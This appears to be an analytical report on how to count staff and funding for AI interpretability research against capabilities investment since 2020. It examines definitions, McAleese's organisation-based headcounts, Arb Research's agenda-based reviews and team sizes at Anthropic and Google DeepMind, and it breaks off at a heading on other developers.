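# Staff and funding for interpretability research compared with investment in AI capabilities since 2020

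## What is counted as interpretability work and as capabilities work

Interpretability researchers examine an AI model's internal workings to try to explain why it behaves as it does. AI companies, universities, nonprofits and independent researchers do this work alongside the effort to make models more capable. No official body counts the staff or funding for either kind of work.

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that AI as a whole is "further ahead than our efforts at interpretability". He described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence", urged rival companies to put more resources into interpretability, and set his own company a goal for 2027. His claim compares what researchers understand about models with what models can do. Staff and budgets show only how much effort goes into each side,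 so they can't settle which is ahead.

### How researchers trace an answer

Developers choose how to train a model, but training sets the billions of numbers inside it, and nobody writes the rules those numbers encode. Interpretability researchers look for features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and for circuits, which are chains of features that lead to an answer.

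*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a well-known example of interpretability work. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, answered "Austin". It might have memorised the answer, or it might have first identified the state as Texas. The researchers built a stand-in for the model from more readable features and graphed which features influenced which. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph was only a hypothesis about the real model, so they tested it there by suppressing the Texas features and switching on California features, which they had found with a matching question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". They concluded that the model does reason in two steps here,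 alongside some "shortcut" reasoning.

This was slow work. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reported that a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. The work now takes less labour, at least for questions of this type. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), language models do the sorting that people used to do by hand, and this automated labelling method recovered the intermediate step in 97 of 100 two-step questions. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) repeated the Texas-for-California swap on a small open model with a simpler technique. Their viewer runs on a laptop, and an edit takes four to six seconds. Neither result shows that the methods work on long chains of reasoning in the largest models. But a researcher can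 probably do more in a year in 2026 than in 2021, and headcounts don't measure that difference.

### The narrow count and the wide count

The Dallas experiment belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the specific internal features and computations that produce an output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides interpretability research into three threads. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers study how a model solves a whole class of problems. In the second thread, they build models that people can read by design, such as decision trees. In the third, they study why a model made one particular decision, usually by scoring how much each part of the input contributed. Much of the work in explainable AI, an older and larger academic field that produces explanations of model decisions for users, is of this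 third kind. For instance, a tool might show a loan applicant which entries on the form lowered her score. Researchers can often build such a tool without studying the model's internal computation.

A narrow count of interpretability work includes only the people or money devoted mainly to mechanistic interpretability. A wide count adds explainable AI, part-time work and probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a model's internal activity to detect whether some concept is present. Counts of people also differ in their unit. Two people working half time count as two in a headcount but as one in full-time equivalents (FTE), which add up working time.

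Four imaginary people show how much this matters. The engineer's half-time is an assumption.

| Person | Narrow count (FTE) | Wide count (FTE) |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher working full time on sparse autoencoders | 1 | 1 |
| Full-time doctoral student in explainable AI | 0 | 1 |
| Engineer who spends half her time running probes for a model's release report | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety researcher who uses interpretability one day a week | 0 | 0.2 |
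| Total | 1 | 2.7 |

Counting each person under the wide definition gives 4. The same four people can therefore be correctly counted as 1, 2.7 or 4, depending on the definition and unit. It makes little sense to compare the field's rival headcounts before checking which definition and unit each one uses.

The sparse-autoencoder researcher is the easiest of the four to classify. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to break a model's internal activity into separate, more readable features. Amodei credits the technique with ending a period when most of that activity looked like a jumble. Her work could still fall outside the strictest technical meaning of "mechanistic", which few people now use. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) found in *Mechanistic?* that this meaning requires a claim about causes, and a researcher who only catalogues features, without intervening on them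 as in the Dallas experiment, makes no such claim.

The engineer is the most disputable case. Sharkey and colleagues class probes under mechanistic interpretability, so a count based on their review would move her into the narrow column. The argument for leaving her out is that a probe finds a correlation with a concept chosen in advance but doesn't explain how the model computes anything. It is also unclear whether running an established tool before a release is research. But Amodei expects tests on model internals to become a key part of how Anthropic checks its most capable models, and a count that excludes the people who run these tests would miss one of the field's main uses.

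With the safety researcher the trouble is practical. A list of team members records her as one or as zero, and she is neither.

Counts of interpretability work also depend on how researchers label it. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe four uses of "mechanistic interpretability": causal explanation only, any inspection of a model's internals, the work of one particular community that grew up around worries about AI safety, and interpretability research in general. The label has attracted students and grant money, and language researchers who were already doing similar work under other names have increasingly adopted it. A narrow count that relies on how people describe themselves can therefore grow without anyone changing what they do. A keyword search will also miss some academics, because according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) they have not broadly taken up the term. These two errors don't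 cancel, because relabelling distorts the field's measured growth rate, while a steady undercount of academics makes the field look smaller but leaves its growth rate roughly right.

### Where capabilities work begins and ends

Capabilities work is research, engineering and computing aimed at making models able to do more. It includes designing better training methods, preparing training data and running the training. Using a finished model to answer customers' questions doesn't count, because it doesn't add to what the model can do.

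The boundary between interpretability and capabilities work is hard to find in a company's accounts. The largest cost is computing power, or compute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes compute as the specialised chips, data centres and power that companies need both to train models and to run them for customers. The same hardware can do either job. Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in a prospectus, the document a company must issue before it sells shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that the company runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

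Anthropic counts the cost of running Claude for paying customers as "cost of revenue." Its "research and development" heading covers mostly the compute for training and for research into new models, along with its own staff's use of Claude. This second heading is the closest figure to capabilities spending, but it is too broad because it presumably also includes the interpretability team's computing and other safety research.

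Interpretability work can also make models better products, and Sharkey and colleagues list several ways. Researchers who know which parts of a computation don't affect the answer can skip those parts to make the model faster. Researchers who can see how a model handles particular examples can choose better training data, and they may be able to remove faults in its reasoning. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially, especially in industries that place a high value on explaining decisions. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that some people in the AI safety community argued against publishing interpretability results at all because they feared that publication would speed up dangerous capabilities.

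The workable rule is to sort work by its main aim. Research meant to explain a model counts as interpretability even if an engineer later uses a finding from it to make the model cheaper to run. Outsiders can rarely observe aims, so in practice they rely on job titles and team names.

If 2 of a company's 100 researchers work on interpretability, mistakenly leaving them in the capabilities total changes the ratio of interpretability to capabilities researchers from 2:98 to 2:100, which is negligible next to the other uncertainties. Counting the cost of serving customers as capabilities spending is a bigger error, since it was a little over a quarter of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill in the first half of 2026, according to figures from Tom's Hardware.

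### People, money, computing power and papers

Comparisons between the two sides use four quantities, and each has its own blind spots.

Headcount is the most direct measure of effort, but a list of permanent employees may well miss fellows, outside collaborators and independent researchers. Anthropic released free software for tracing circuits in 2025, and participants in its Fellows programme led the project together with an outside group, Decode Research (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). One of the three people behind *MicroLens* is an independent researcher.

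Spending figures include differences that a headcount leaves out, such as the gap between a doctoral student's stipend and a salary at a frontier company (one that trains the most capable general models). They also include equipment and computing. Because spending includes salaries, adding a grant to a count of the researchers it pays counts the same effort twice.

A low figure for interpretability is easiest to misread when it measures computing power. Training a frontier model takes enormous amounts of computing power, while interpretability experiments vary widely in how much they need. The stand-in model for the Dallas experiment had 30 million features, but *MicroLens* runs on a laptop, and Amodei points out that researchers can study many parts of the subject without huge computing resources. A small share might mean that a company gives its interpretability team too little computing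 power, or only that the team's experiments are small.

Papers are easy to count because they are public and dated, but a count will understate early interpretability work and exaggerate the growth that followed. Until mid-2023, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely in academic venues. Companies also publish selectively, as Sharkey and colleagues observe. This probably hides more capabilities work than interpretability work, because a new training method is worth a lot of money to a competitor.

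### Levels, shares, growth rates and commitments

A hypothetical company has 10 interpretability researchers among 500 technical staff, and four years later it has 40 among 4,000. The level, or absolute amount, of interpretability work has quadrupled, while its share of the total has halved from 2% to 1%. The annual growth rate was about 41% for interpretability staff and about 68% for technical staff as a whole.

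The level and the share are both accurate here, but the level looks encouraging and the share does not. Which one matters for Amodei's race depends on how much work it takes to understand a model. If the amount is roughly fixed, 40 people will finish it faster than 10 did, whatever their colleagues are doing. If it grows with every new model, the 40 may be losing ground. A share also depends on the total used, so the total should be named. If the invented company has a safety division of 200 that includes the interpretability team, the same 40 people are 1% of technical staff and 20% of safety staff. Growth rates look most impressive when the starting number is tiny, since a team that goes from two people to six has tripled.

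Funding commitments can be mistaken for yearly spending. A commitment is money that someone has promised or raised for use over several years. A three-year grant of $3 million is a $3 million commitment but, if the recipient spends it evenly, $1 million of yearly spending. An investment round in a start-up is also a commitment, but the start-up has no fixed schedule for spending the money and can hold it for a long time. According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and had $131 billion on hand.

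The largest commitments in AI are agreements to buy computing power. Anthropic reported $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure expenses for the first half of 2026. Its purchase agreements are far larger, but The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that the company has to book capacity years ahead, that some agreements are conditional, and that it may spend less than the agreed amounts. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that the company expects part of the committed spending before the end of 2030 and substantially all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. The total is redacted in the public version of the prospectus, and the totals in the press measure different things. One covers spending the company expected over a decade, and another combines firm and potential purchases.

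Dividing one year of interpretability salaries by a capabilities total that runs to 2045 makes interpretability look many times more neglected than it is. It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake by comparing an interpretability start-up's whole investment round with a single year of capabilities spending.

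## Researcher counts taken from lists of organisations

One way to estimate how many people do interpretability research is to list the organisations that might employ them, estimate the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each, assign each organisation to a category, and add up the FTEs in the relevant category. Public web pages provide enough information to do this, though it takes patience. The total depends on the compiler's judgements at each step, and because the field is so small, a few of those judgements can change it a lot.

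Stephen McAleese has twice used lists of organisations to count researchers in technical AI safety, meaning research on AI systems themselves as opposed to policy or advocacy. In 2022 he estimated about 300 full-time equivalents (FTEs). His entries summed to 277, with lower bounds summing to 99 and upper bounds to 558. Of the 277, 80 were people outside the listed organisations, such as independent researchers and students. The 2022 count had no category for interpretability, so it is mostly useful as historical background.

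McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) doubled his earlier figure to about 600. The first version listed 620 active FTEs at 68 organisations, but it counted Apart Research, which runs short research sprints, twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in another. The version corrected after a reader spotted the duplicate lists Apart once, with 30 FTEs, and has a total of 604 FTEs at 67 organisations. McAleese also fitted an exponential curve to the years from 2010 to 2025 and found that technical FTEs grew by 21% a year.

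This time every organisation has a category, and ten of them carry the label "Interpretability".

| Organisation | Founded | FTEs in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | 40 |
| Goodfire | 2024 | 29 |
| Transluce | 2024 | 15 |
| David Bau's group | 2022 | 12 |
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 |
| Max Tegmark's group | 2022 | 5 |
| Tilde | 2024 | 5 |
| Guide Labs | 2024 | 4 |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 |
| Decode Research | 2024 | 2 |
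| Total | | 122 |

The 122 is the sum of McAleese's rows, and he does not state it in his text. It is about 20% of his technical total. Anthropic accounts for a third of it, and Goodfire, a for-profit interpretability company, for almost a quarter. The two university groups have 17 FTEs between them. The other 65 are at the seven start-ups and nonprofits, including Goodfire, and most of these organisations are tiny. Simplex, which studies what a model has to track to predict what comes next, has two people.

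McAleese says he found organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI search tool, then visited their websites himself. For each one, he looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published output, then made what he calls "an intuitive guess" of its number of researchers. He gave ranges in 2022 but not in 2025. For a group the size of Timaeus, which studies how structure forms inside a model during training, a count based on the team page is probably accurate to within one or two people. The method is much less reliable for a company with thousands of employees.

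### One label for a whole organisation

McAleese assigns each organisation to a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's researchers count as interpretability researchers. None of Google DeepMind's 30 do, because he lists that company under miscellaneous technical safety research. Yet when a reader asked how he had arrived at his numbers for the big companies, he gave Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team as an example of a team he had included. Those researchers are therefore in his total of 604 but not in the 122 he counts under interpretability.

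Anthropic's row may have the opposite problem. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) names 13 safety teams at Anthropic. One is called Interpretability. Another, Model Psychiatry, is led by Jack Lindsey, the lead author of the Dallas experiment, and a narrow count should probably include it too. Most of the others work on areas such as red-teaming, safeguards and the model's character. If the 40 was meant to cover all of Anthropic's technical safety staff, the number working on interpretability would be smaller. But several readers thought McAleese's figures for the big companies were too low, so 40 might coincidentally be about right for interpretability alone. Anthropic's own statements about its team are a better guide than McAleese's estimate.

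The total depends heavily on how researchers at three companies are classified. Excluding Anthropic lowers it to 82, while keeping Anthropic and adding all 30 researchers from Google DeepMind and all 15 from OpenAI raises it to 167, about twice as many. Neither extreme is plausible, since all three companies have some interpretability researchers and some safety researchers who do other things.

Smaller organisations raise the same difficulty. McAleese puts the UK's AI Security Institute (50 FTEs) and Apollo Research (19) under "Evals", the testing of what models can and will do. But Apollo also had an interpretability programme in 2024, according to *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), and researchers at the AI Security Institute have looked inside models for signs that they are deliberately underperforming on tests. McAleese lists EleutherAI, which builds open models and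 tools, under "LLM safety" with 5 FTEs for the whole organisation. The 2024 review's estimate for EleutherAI's interpretability team alone was 6.

Compilers can disagree even about a specialist organisation such as Transluce. McAleese counts all 15 of its people as interpretability staff, while Arb Research placed its work, building open tools that use AI systems to explain other AI systems, under the heading "Make AI solve it". Under the definition of interpretability used for narrow and wide counts, McAleese's choice seems better for Transluce's tools that describe what individual neurons respond to, but Arb Research's seems better for its agents that search for strange behaviour from the outside.

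### People the list doesn't reach

Ben, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), objected that McAleese's count measured the number of people at AI safety organisations rather than the number working on AI safety. He works on technical safety in academia and knew of many researchers there who do such work without calling it safety or belonging to an organisation with safety in its description. He conceded that the list also overcounts, because some employees of safety organisations do other jobs, but he expected the undercount to be larger.

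Ben could check one row directly, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which McAleese had at 10 full-time equivalents and Ben put at 18. Ben also pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly call themselves AI safety groups. The technical list has one research group in China, Yaodong Yang's at Peking University.

McAleese agreed with the main point. He said that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field, and gave the example of a researcher who splits her time between ordinary work on language models and new alignment methods. She would not appear in his count. He considered adding a row for such people. His 2022 count included a row of 80 "others", but the 2025 list has no equivalent, so the two totals are not directly comparable. The total rose from 277 in 2022 to 604 in 2025, or about 30% a year. If the 80 are excluded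 so that both years cover only listed organisations, growth was about 45% a year.

Ben's objection probably applies more strongly to interpretability than to AI safety as a whole, because many academics study the internals of models for reasons unrelated to safety, often under another name. McAleese's interpretability category includes only two university groups, and explainable AI doesn't appear anywhere. The 122 therefore covers only people at organisations that are part of the AI safety world and also do interpretability.

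Another reader tried to estimate the size of the undercount. He noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years were consistently higher in later editions. The estimate for 2016, for example, rose from under 50 technical researchers to over 100. If each new edition includes people left out of earlier ones, the current edition must also be incomplete, and the reader extrapolated that the true number is 50% to 100% higher. For interpretability, that would mean 183 to 244 FTEs.

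I don't think the extrapolation holds up as it stands.

McAleese replied that he had added organisations but had also changed how he fills in past years. The second change raises old figures without showing that anyone is missing from today's count. Some undercount is still very likely, given CHAI's 18 and another reader's belief that Google DeepMind's safety team has more than 40 people, but the size of the undercount is unknown.

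### Present sizes carried back to the founding year

The change in method greatly affects the estimate of growth since 2020. In the comments on his update on the forum LessWrong, McAleese confirmed that he gives each organisation its present size in every year since its founding. His table lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind, founded in 2010, so his curve includes all 30 from that year. He accepted that this was probably too high. In 2022 he had assumed that organisations grow in a straight line from a small start. That suits a steadily growing group better, but he noted that it is inaccurate for one that hires quickly and then levels off.

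The table below, calculated from McAleese's rows, applies both assumptions to the ten interpretability organisations. The last column assumes that each organisation had one FTE in its founding year and added staff evenly until 2025.

| Year | Present size in every year | Straight-line growth from one FTE |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40 | 1 |
| 2022 | 57 | 13 |
| 2023 | 65 | 29 |
| 2024 | 122 | 53 |
| 2025 | 122 | 122 |

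From 2022 to 2025 the middle column grows by 29% a year and the last column by 112% a year. Both columns use the same data, so the difference comes entirely from a guess about how organisations hire.

The total in the middle column can rise only when somebody founds an organisation, because it doesn't include later hiring. It nearly doubled in 2024 because six organisations were founded, including Goodfire, which is counted at its full 2025 staff of 29 from its first year. The total then stays flat because the list, which McAleese compiled in September, has no interpretability organisation founded in 2025. This does not show that interpretability hiring stopped that year.

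The one independent check is McAleese's own 2022 estimate that Anthropic had 15 technical safety staff, with a range of 5 to 40. The middle column gives Anthropic 40 for that year. Substituting 15 gives an interpretability total of 32 for 2022 and growth of about 56% a year to 2025, roughly midway between the two columns on a ratio scale. McAleese had low confidence in the 15, but he did estimate it at the time. Growth of about 50% a year looks more believable for these ten organisations than either 29% or 112%, and it is well above the 21% that McAleese found for technical safety as a whole.

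That comparison needs care, because the 21% comes from a curve that starts in 2010 and also applies organisations' present sizes to earlier years. That rate shouldn't be used as the growth rate of interpretability since 2020.

### Counting by research agenda

A yearly series of reviews counts people by research agenda, a line of work that several organisations may share, instead of giving each organisation one label. An interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind is therefore counted under interpretability even if her colleagues work on other topics. The series began in 2023 with *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety*, and the 2025 edition is the Arb Research review already mentioned.

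The compilers call their reviews shallow and describe themselves as non-specialists in nearly everything they cover. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and two hours in 2025. For the 2025 edition, Arb Research collected more than 3,000 links, kept about 800, and asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts they knew. It explains in some detail how it gathered the papers, but not how it estimated FTEs from papers and names. It also used language models to help with sorting, and a commenter from AE Studio, a firm with its own entry, found that three of the paper titles listed for his firm didn't exist. The entry now has the real titles. Nothing suggests that the FTE figures have the same fault, but they deserve no more trust than a well-read outsider's guess.

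The 2025 edition has 14 entries under "White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)". The largest is reverse engineering, the attempt to work out a model's internal algorithms, at 100 to 200 FTEs. Monitoring concepts inside a model and sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders, each have 50 to 100. Activation engineering, in which researchers change a model's internal activity to steer its behaviour, has 20 to 100. Tracing behaviour to particular training examples has 30 to 60, and the smallest entry, on parallels with human learning, has 4. The 14 ranges total 384 to 934 FTEs.

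That sum is not a reliable headcount because the entries overlap heavily. Arb Research warns that people and work can appear in more than one place. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is among the named researchers in five of the 14 entries. Two entries, "pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability", have the same ten names and the same range of 30 to 60. Those names include Dario Amodei, who presumably spends most of his working time running Anthropic.

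Reverse engineering and sparse coding are the most relevant entries for a narrow count. They total 150 to 300 FTEs if nobody works on both, but only the 100 to 200 FTEs listed for reverse engineering if everyone in sparse coding also works on it. The agenda method therefore gives roughly 100 to 300 FTEs, and 122 is near the bottom of that range.

McAleese's list probably undercounts interpretability researchers. The names under reverse engineering include Leo Gao of OpenAI, which McAleese files under "LLM safety", and Yonatan Belinkov, an academic whose group isn't on McAleese's list. McAleese's rows can also include people at interpretability organisations who aren't researchers, and a company like Goodfire presumably has some, but the missing researchers at other companies and universities seem likely to outnumber them. A figure of 150 to 250 researchers for the autumn of 2025 would be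 compatible with both methods, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they share many of the same public sources.

The lists agree best on small groups. McAleese counts 8 people at Timaeus, while the shallow reviewers counted 10 in 2023 and "10+?" in 2024. At Simplex, he counts 2 and they counted 1 to 10. Some of these groups have shrunk, which a list that applies current sizes to earlier years can't show. The reviewers counted about 12 FTEs and about 50 part-time volunteers working on interpretability at EleutherAI in 2023, and 6 FTEs a year later. They counted 5 people in 2023 and 1 to 10 in 2024 at Jessica Rumbelow's start-up, which sells interpretability tools and is missing from McAleese's table.

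Since the reviews come out every year, it is tempting to read a trend from them.

| Line of work | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability in general | 80? | 100+ | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | no separate entry | 10–50 | 50–100 |
| How structure forms during training | 10 | 10+? | 10–50 |

The lists show growth but reveal little about its size. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of people working on sparse autoencoders might have stayed at 50 or grown from 10 to 100. The categories also changed. In 2023 the general entry still covered work on sparse features, which got its own entry the next year. The 2024 edition had seven entries under interpretability, and the lower ends of their ranges add up to 129. The 2025 edition had 14, with lower ends that add up to 384. But the compilers had also divided the subject more finely, searched more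 thoroughly, and added topics such as training-data attribution that had not been under the heading before, so these totals don't show that the field tripled in a year.

Arb Research gives a growth rate for technical AI safety as a whole of "around 20% a year", almost the same as McAleese's 21%. But Arb Research doesn't explain how it got the number, and McAleese had published his a few months earlier, so the two may not be independent.

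### How large the field was in 2020 and 2021

Estimates from the time are scarce, and they cover all of technical AI safety. McAleese collected several in 2022. An article in Vox estimated that about 50 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety in 2020. A 2021 presentation estimated that fewer than 100 people worked full time on technical alignment research. Benjamin Todd, writing in 2022, thought there were about 100, in roughly ten groups of ten, up from about 30 in 2017. The research and careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimated 300 for the same year, but that counted everyone working to reduce existential risk from AI, and its 90% interval ran from 100 to 1,500.

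The organisations on McAleese's 2025 list that already existed in 2020 add up to 154 FTEs, three times the Vox figure for that year. The gap is partly because the total uses the organisations' present sizes, and probably also because the list has a broader definition of who counts. One reader who was around in 2015 recalled at most 30 people doing what he would have called research on existential risk from AI, while McAleese's figure for that year is about 50.

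Depending on the starting count, technical AI safety grew by about 31% a year between 2020 and 2025 (from 154 to 604) or about 65% a year (from 50 to 604). The lower rate is probably too low, since most organisations that existed in 2020 were presumably smaller then, and the higher rate is probably too high, because it compares a strict early count with a generous late one.

The list provides no 2020 baseline for interpretability. The oldest of the ten organisations dates from 2021, so the method counts nobody in the field in 2020, when academics were already studying the internals of language models. If interpretability had the same 20% share of technical safety that it has on the 2025 list, the Vox figure would imply about 10 people in 2020, and the 2021 presentation would imply fewer than 20 a year later. McAleese's row for Anthropic, then in its first year, has 40 people in 2021, which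 would have been at least two-fifths of everyone in technical alignment research.

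## Interpretability staff inside the frontier companies

Frontier companies seldom publish how many people they employ to do interpretability research. Anthropic disclosed the size of its interpretability team in 2024 and the size of the whole company in its stock-market filing of October 2026. For Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the only evidence is a few names, some estimates of all safety staff, and one rough upper limit.

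### Anthropic

Anthropic's team grew out of earlier work by Chris Olah, one of the company's founders. Amodei describes him as one of the first people to try to study systematically how neural networks work inside. Olah did this research at Google and then at OpenAI, when the field mostly studied models that process images. When he and Amodei left to start Anthropic, they made interpretability central to the new company and turned to language models. Olah is the team's research lead, according to an Anthropic job advert that traces the team's papers back to work its members did before joining.

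The only firm figure for team size comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes published in April 2024, when the team had 17 people. The team had hired ten people during 2023 and kept hiring in 2024, so it probably began 2023 with about seven. The true number could be lower if some of the 17 joined in early 2024, or higher if anyone had left.

In the same notes, Anthropic estimated that the whole field had "perhaps 50 full time positions" in mechanistic interpretability. On that estimate, Anthropic would have about a third of the field, leaving roughly 33 positions across Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the start-ups, the nonprofits and the universities. The shallow review's figure for mechanistic interpretability in 2024 was at least twice as high, at "100+" FTEs. The two estimates may be compatible, because Anthropic may not have counted doctoral students,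 or safety researchers who spend half their week on circuits, as holding full-time positions.

The 40 people McAleese counted at Anthropic in September 2025 could plausibly have been the interpretability team alone, rather than all of the company's technical safety staff. The team had grown from 7 to 17 people in about 15 months, roughly doubling every year. Another 17 months at that pace would have brought it to about 45, and the team did expect to keep growing substantially into 2025. This extrapolation is risky because the team was so small that three resignations would change the result.

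McAleese's method for estimating past staff numbers fits Anthropic's team poorly. He gives Anthropic 40 people in 2024 as well, more than twice the stated 17. Even assuming straight-line growth from one person in 2021 gives about 30. The team evidently grew later and faster than either assumption allows. If Anthropic had 7 interpretability researchers at the end of 2022, the organisations on McAleese's interpretability list had 24 in total that year, and that total grew by about 72% a year to reach 122 in 2025. The earlier estimate of 56% used McAleese's figure of 15 for Anthropic in 2022, which covered all its technical safety staff.

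Even at Anthropic, it is hard to say exactly who counts as interpretability staff. In April 2024 the interpretability team had three main groups, working on dictionary learning (the method behind sparse autoencoders), attention and circuits. It was also setting up a smaller group to design models that would be easier to interpret. This group was to belong to both Interpretability and Pretraining, the team responsible for the first and broadest stage of training a model, and its members would sometimes work on projects for either. If work is classified by its main aim, designing a more interpretable model is interpretability work, but a month spent on an ordinary pretraining project is capabilities work, and a list of team members won't show how they divided their time.

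Reorganisations can also change the count. Jack Lindsey signed two research notes in the April 2024 update and helped compile a third item. By late 2025 he was leading a separate team, Model Psychiatry. A count of only the team called Interpretability would have included him in 2024 and left him out in 2025, although he was still studying what happens inside models.

The table sets the team's size beside the company's.

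| Date | Interpretability team | All employees |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | about 7 (calculated) | 85 |
| Later in 2023 | – | 300 |
| April 2024 | 17 | – |
| End of 2024 | – | about 940 |
| September 2025 | 40 (McAleese's estimate) | about 1,960 (calculated) |
| September 2026 | – | 5,300 |

Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic had grown from 85 employees to 300 since the start of the year. The year was probably 2023, because the company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024. If so, the interpretability team's ten recruits were a small part of an expansion that added more than 200 people.

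The later totals come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) cites the filing as showing about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, after growth of about 170% in the preceding year. That growth rate implies about 1,960 employees in September 2025. Rai (2026), in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, reports that an amended filing puts the increase since the end of 2024 at more than fivefold, which agrees with the two totals. Neither article gives a number for interpretability or safety staff.

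Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* described Anthropic as a company of 3,000 employees in December 2025, more than the roughly 2,300 it would have had by then if it had grown at a steady 170% a year. A burst of hiring that autumn could explain part of the gap, but the filing is the better source because a company can be held liable for what it tells investors there.

Total headcount is a poor proxy for the number of people making models more capable. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* (2026) describes an Anthropic Institute workforce report based on internal employment records. Technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's staff in a year, while sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* (2026) adds that the company roughly tripled in size over a year and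 that technical hiring still rose in absolute terms. Applying the two shares to total headcount in September 2025 and September 2026 gives about 1,200 and 2,970 technical employees, respectively. These figures are approximate because the report and the filing may not cover exactly the same twelve months.

Much of the other growth was commercial. In September 2025, Anthropic planned to triple its international workforce and make its applied AI team five times larger within the year to meet demand from abroad, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025). Interpretability's share of all 5,300 employees therefore depends partly on how many people Anthropic has hired to sell Claude and support its customers.

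The technical total isn't a count of capabilities staff either, since it presumably includes the interpretability team itself, other safety researchers, and engineers who maintain products. Junior employees also fell from 21% to 14% of technical departments after early 2025, and from 27% to 9% of new technical hires, according to NDTV. The average technical employee is therefore probably more experienced than two years earlier, which a headcount doesn't reflect.

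### Google DeepMind

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, according to *Neel Nanda*, his profile at the mentoring programme MATS. The team is part of a larger group, led by Rohin Shah, that works on the safety of artificial general intelligence. McAleese's figure of 30 counts Nanda's team together with the company's other safety researchers. This report has neither a dated headcount for the team nor a company total for the same date, so it can't give a table for DeepMind like the one for Anthropic.

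Anthropic's estimate of the field puts an upper limit on the size of DeepMind's team. If about 33 full-time positions existed outside Anthropic in April 2024, DeepMind's team had fewer than 33 people, and probably far fewer, because the total also included OpenAI and everyone else. The limit depends on Anthropic's figure of "perhaps 50" positions across the field, and it no longer applied by 2025, when Goodfire alone had 29 people on McAleese's list.

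Interpretability groups inside these companies can be small. When DeepMind recruited for a new group, Applied Interpretability, it planned to start with two people, Arthur Conmy and one new hire, who would use information from inside models to make products safer. The company expected the new hire to spend about half her time on new research and half on implementing existing methods, though the balance would vary. She would therefore count as one person in a headcount and as one full-time equivalent (FTE) in a count that includes applied work, but perhaps as half an FTE in a count of research alone. Engineers from the wider safety team would also help, but a list of the group's members would not include them.

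Nanda's whole team then moved in a similar direction. In a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he explained that the team was turning away from the ambition of completely reverse-engineering models and towards work it could test on current models against concrete safety goals. MATS dates his growing doubts about the more ambitious programme to the middle of 2024, and says he has since done less basic science and more work on problems such as monitoring.

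Interpretability staff are hard to count because a team can change its methods without changing its members. If a researcher works on sparse autoencoders in 2024 and on probes that detect dangerous requests in 2026, a narrow count that excludes probing will drop her, though a wider count will not. DeepMind's recruiters were content for the applied group to use any technique that draws on a model's weights or internal activity, whether or not it fit a particular definition of interpretability. A drop in a narrow count for DeepMind after 2024 may therefore reflect a change in methods rather than cuts to the team.

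The company has also gained people from outside. According to the FAR.AI profile *Stefan Heimersheim*, he worked at that nonprofit research organisation until February 2026 and is now at Google DeepMind. Before FAR.AI, he did mechanistic interpretability at Apollo Research. The profile doesn't list his role at DeepMind, so he may not have joined Nanda's team. If he did, the team grew without adding anyone to the field. Growth in company teams overstates growth in the field whenever companies recruit from nonprofits.

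Nanda has mentored about 50 junior researchers, seven of whom have gone on to major AI companies. They didn't necessarily take interpretability jobs, but seven is still a sizeable number for a field that Anthropic estimated at 50 positions in 2024.

### OpenAI, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

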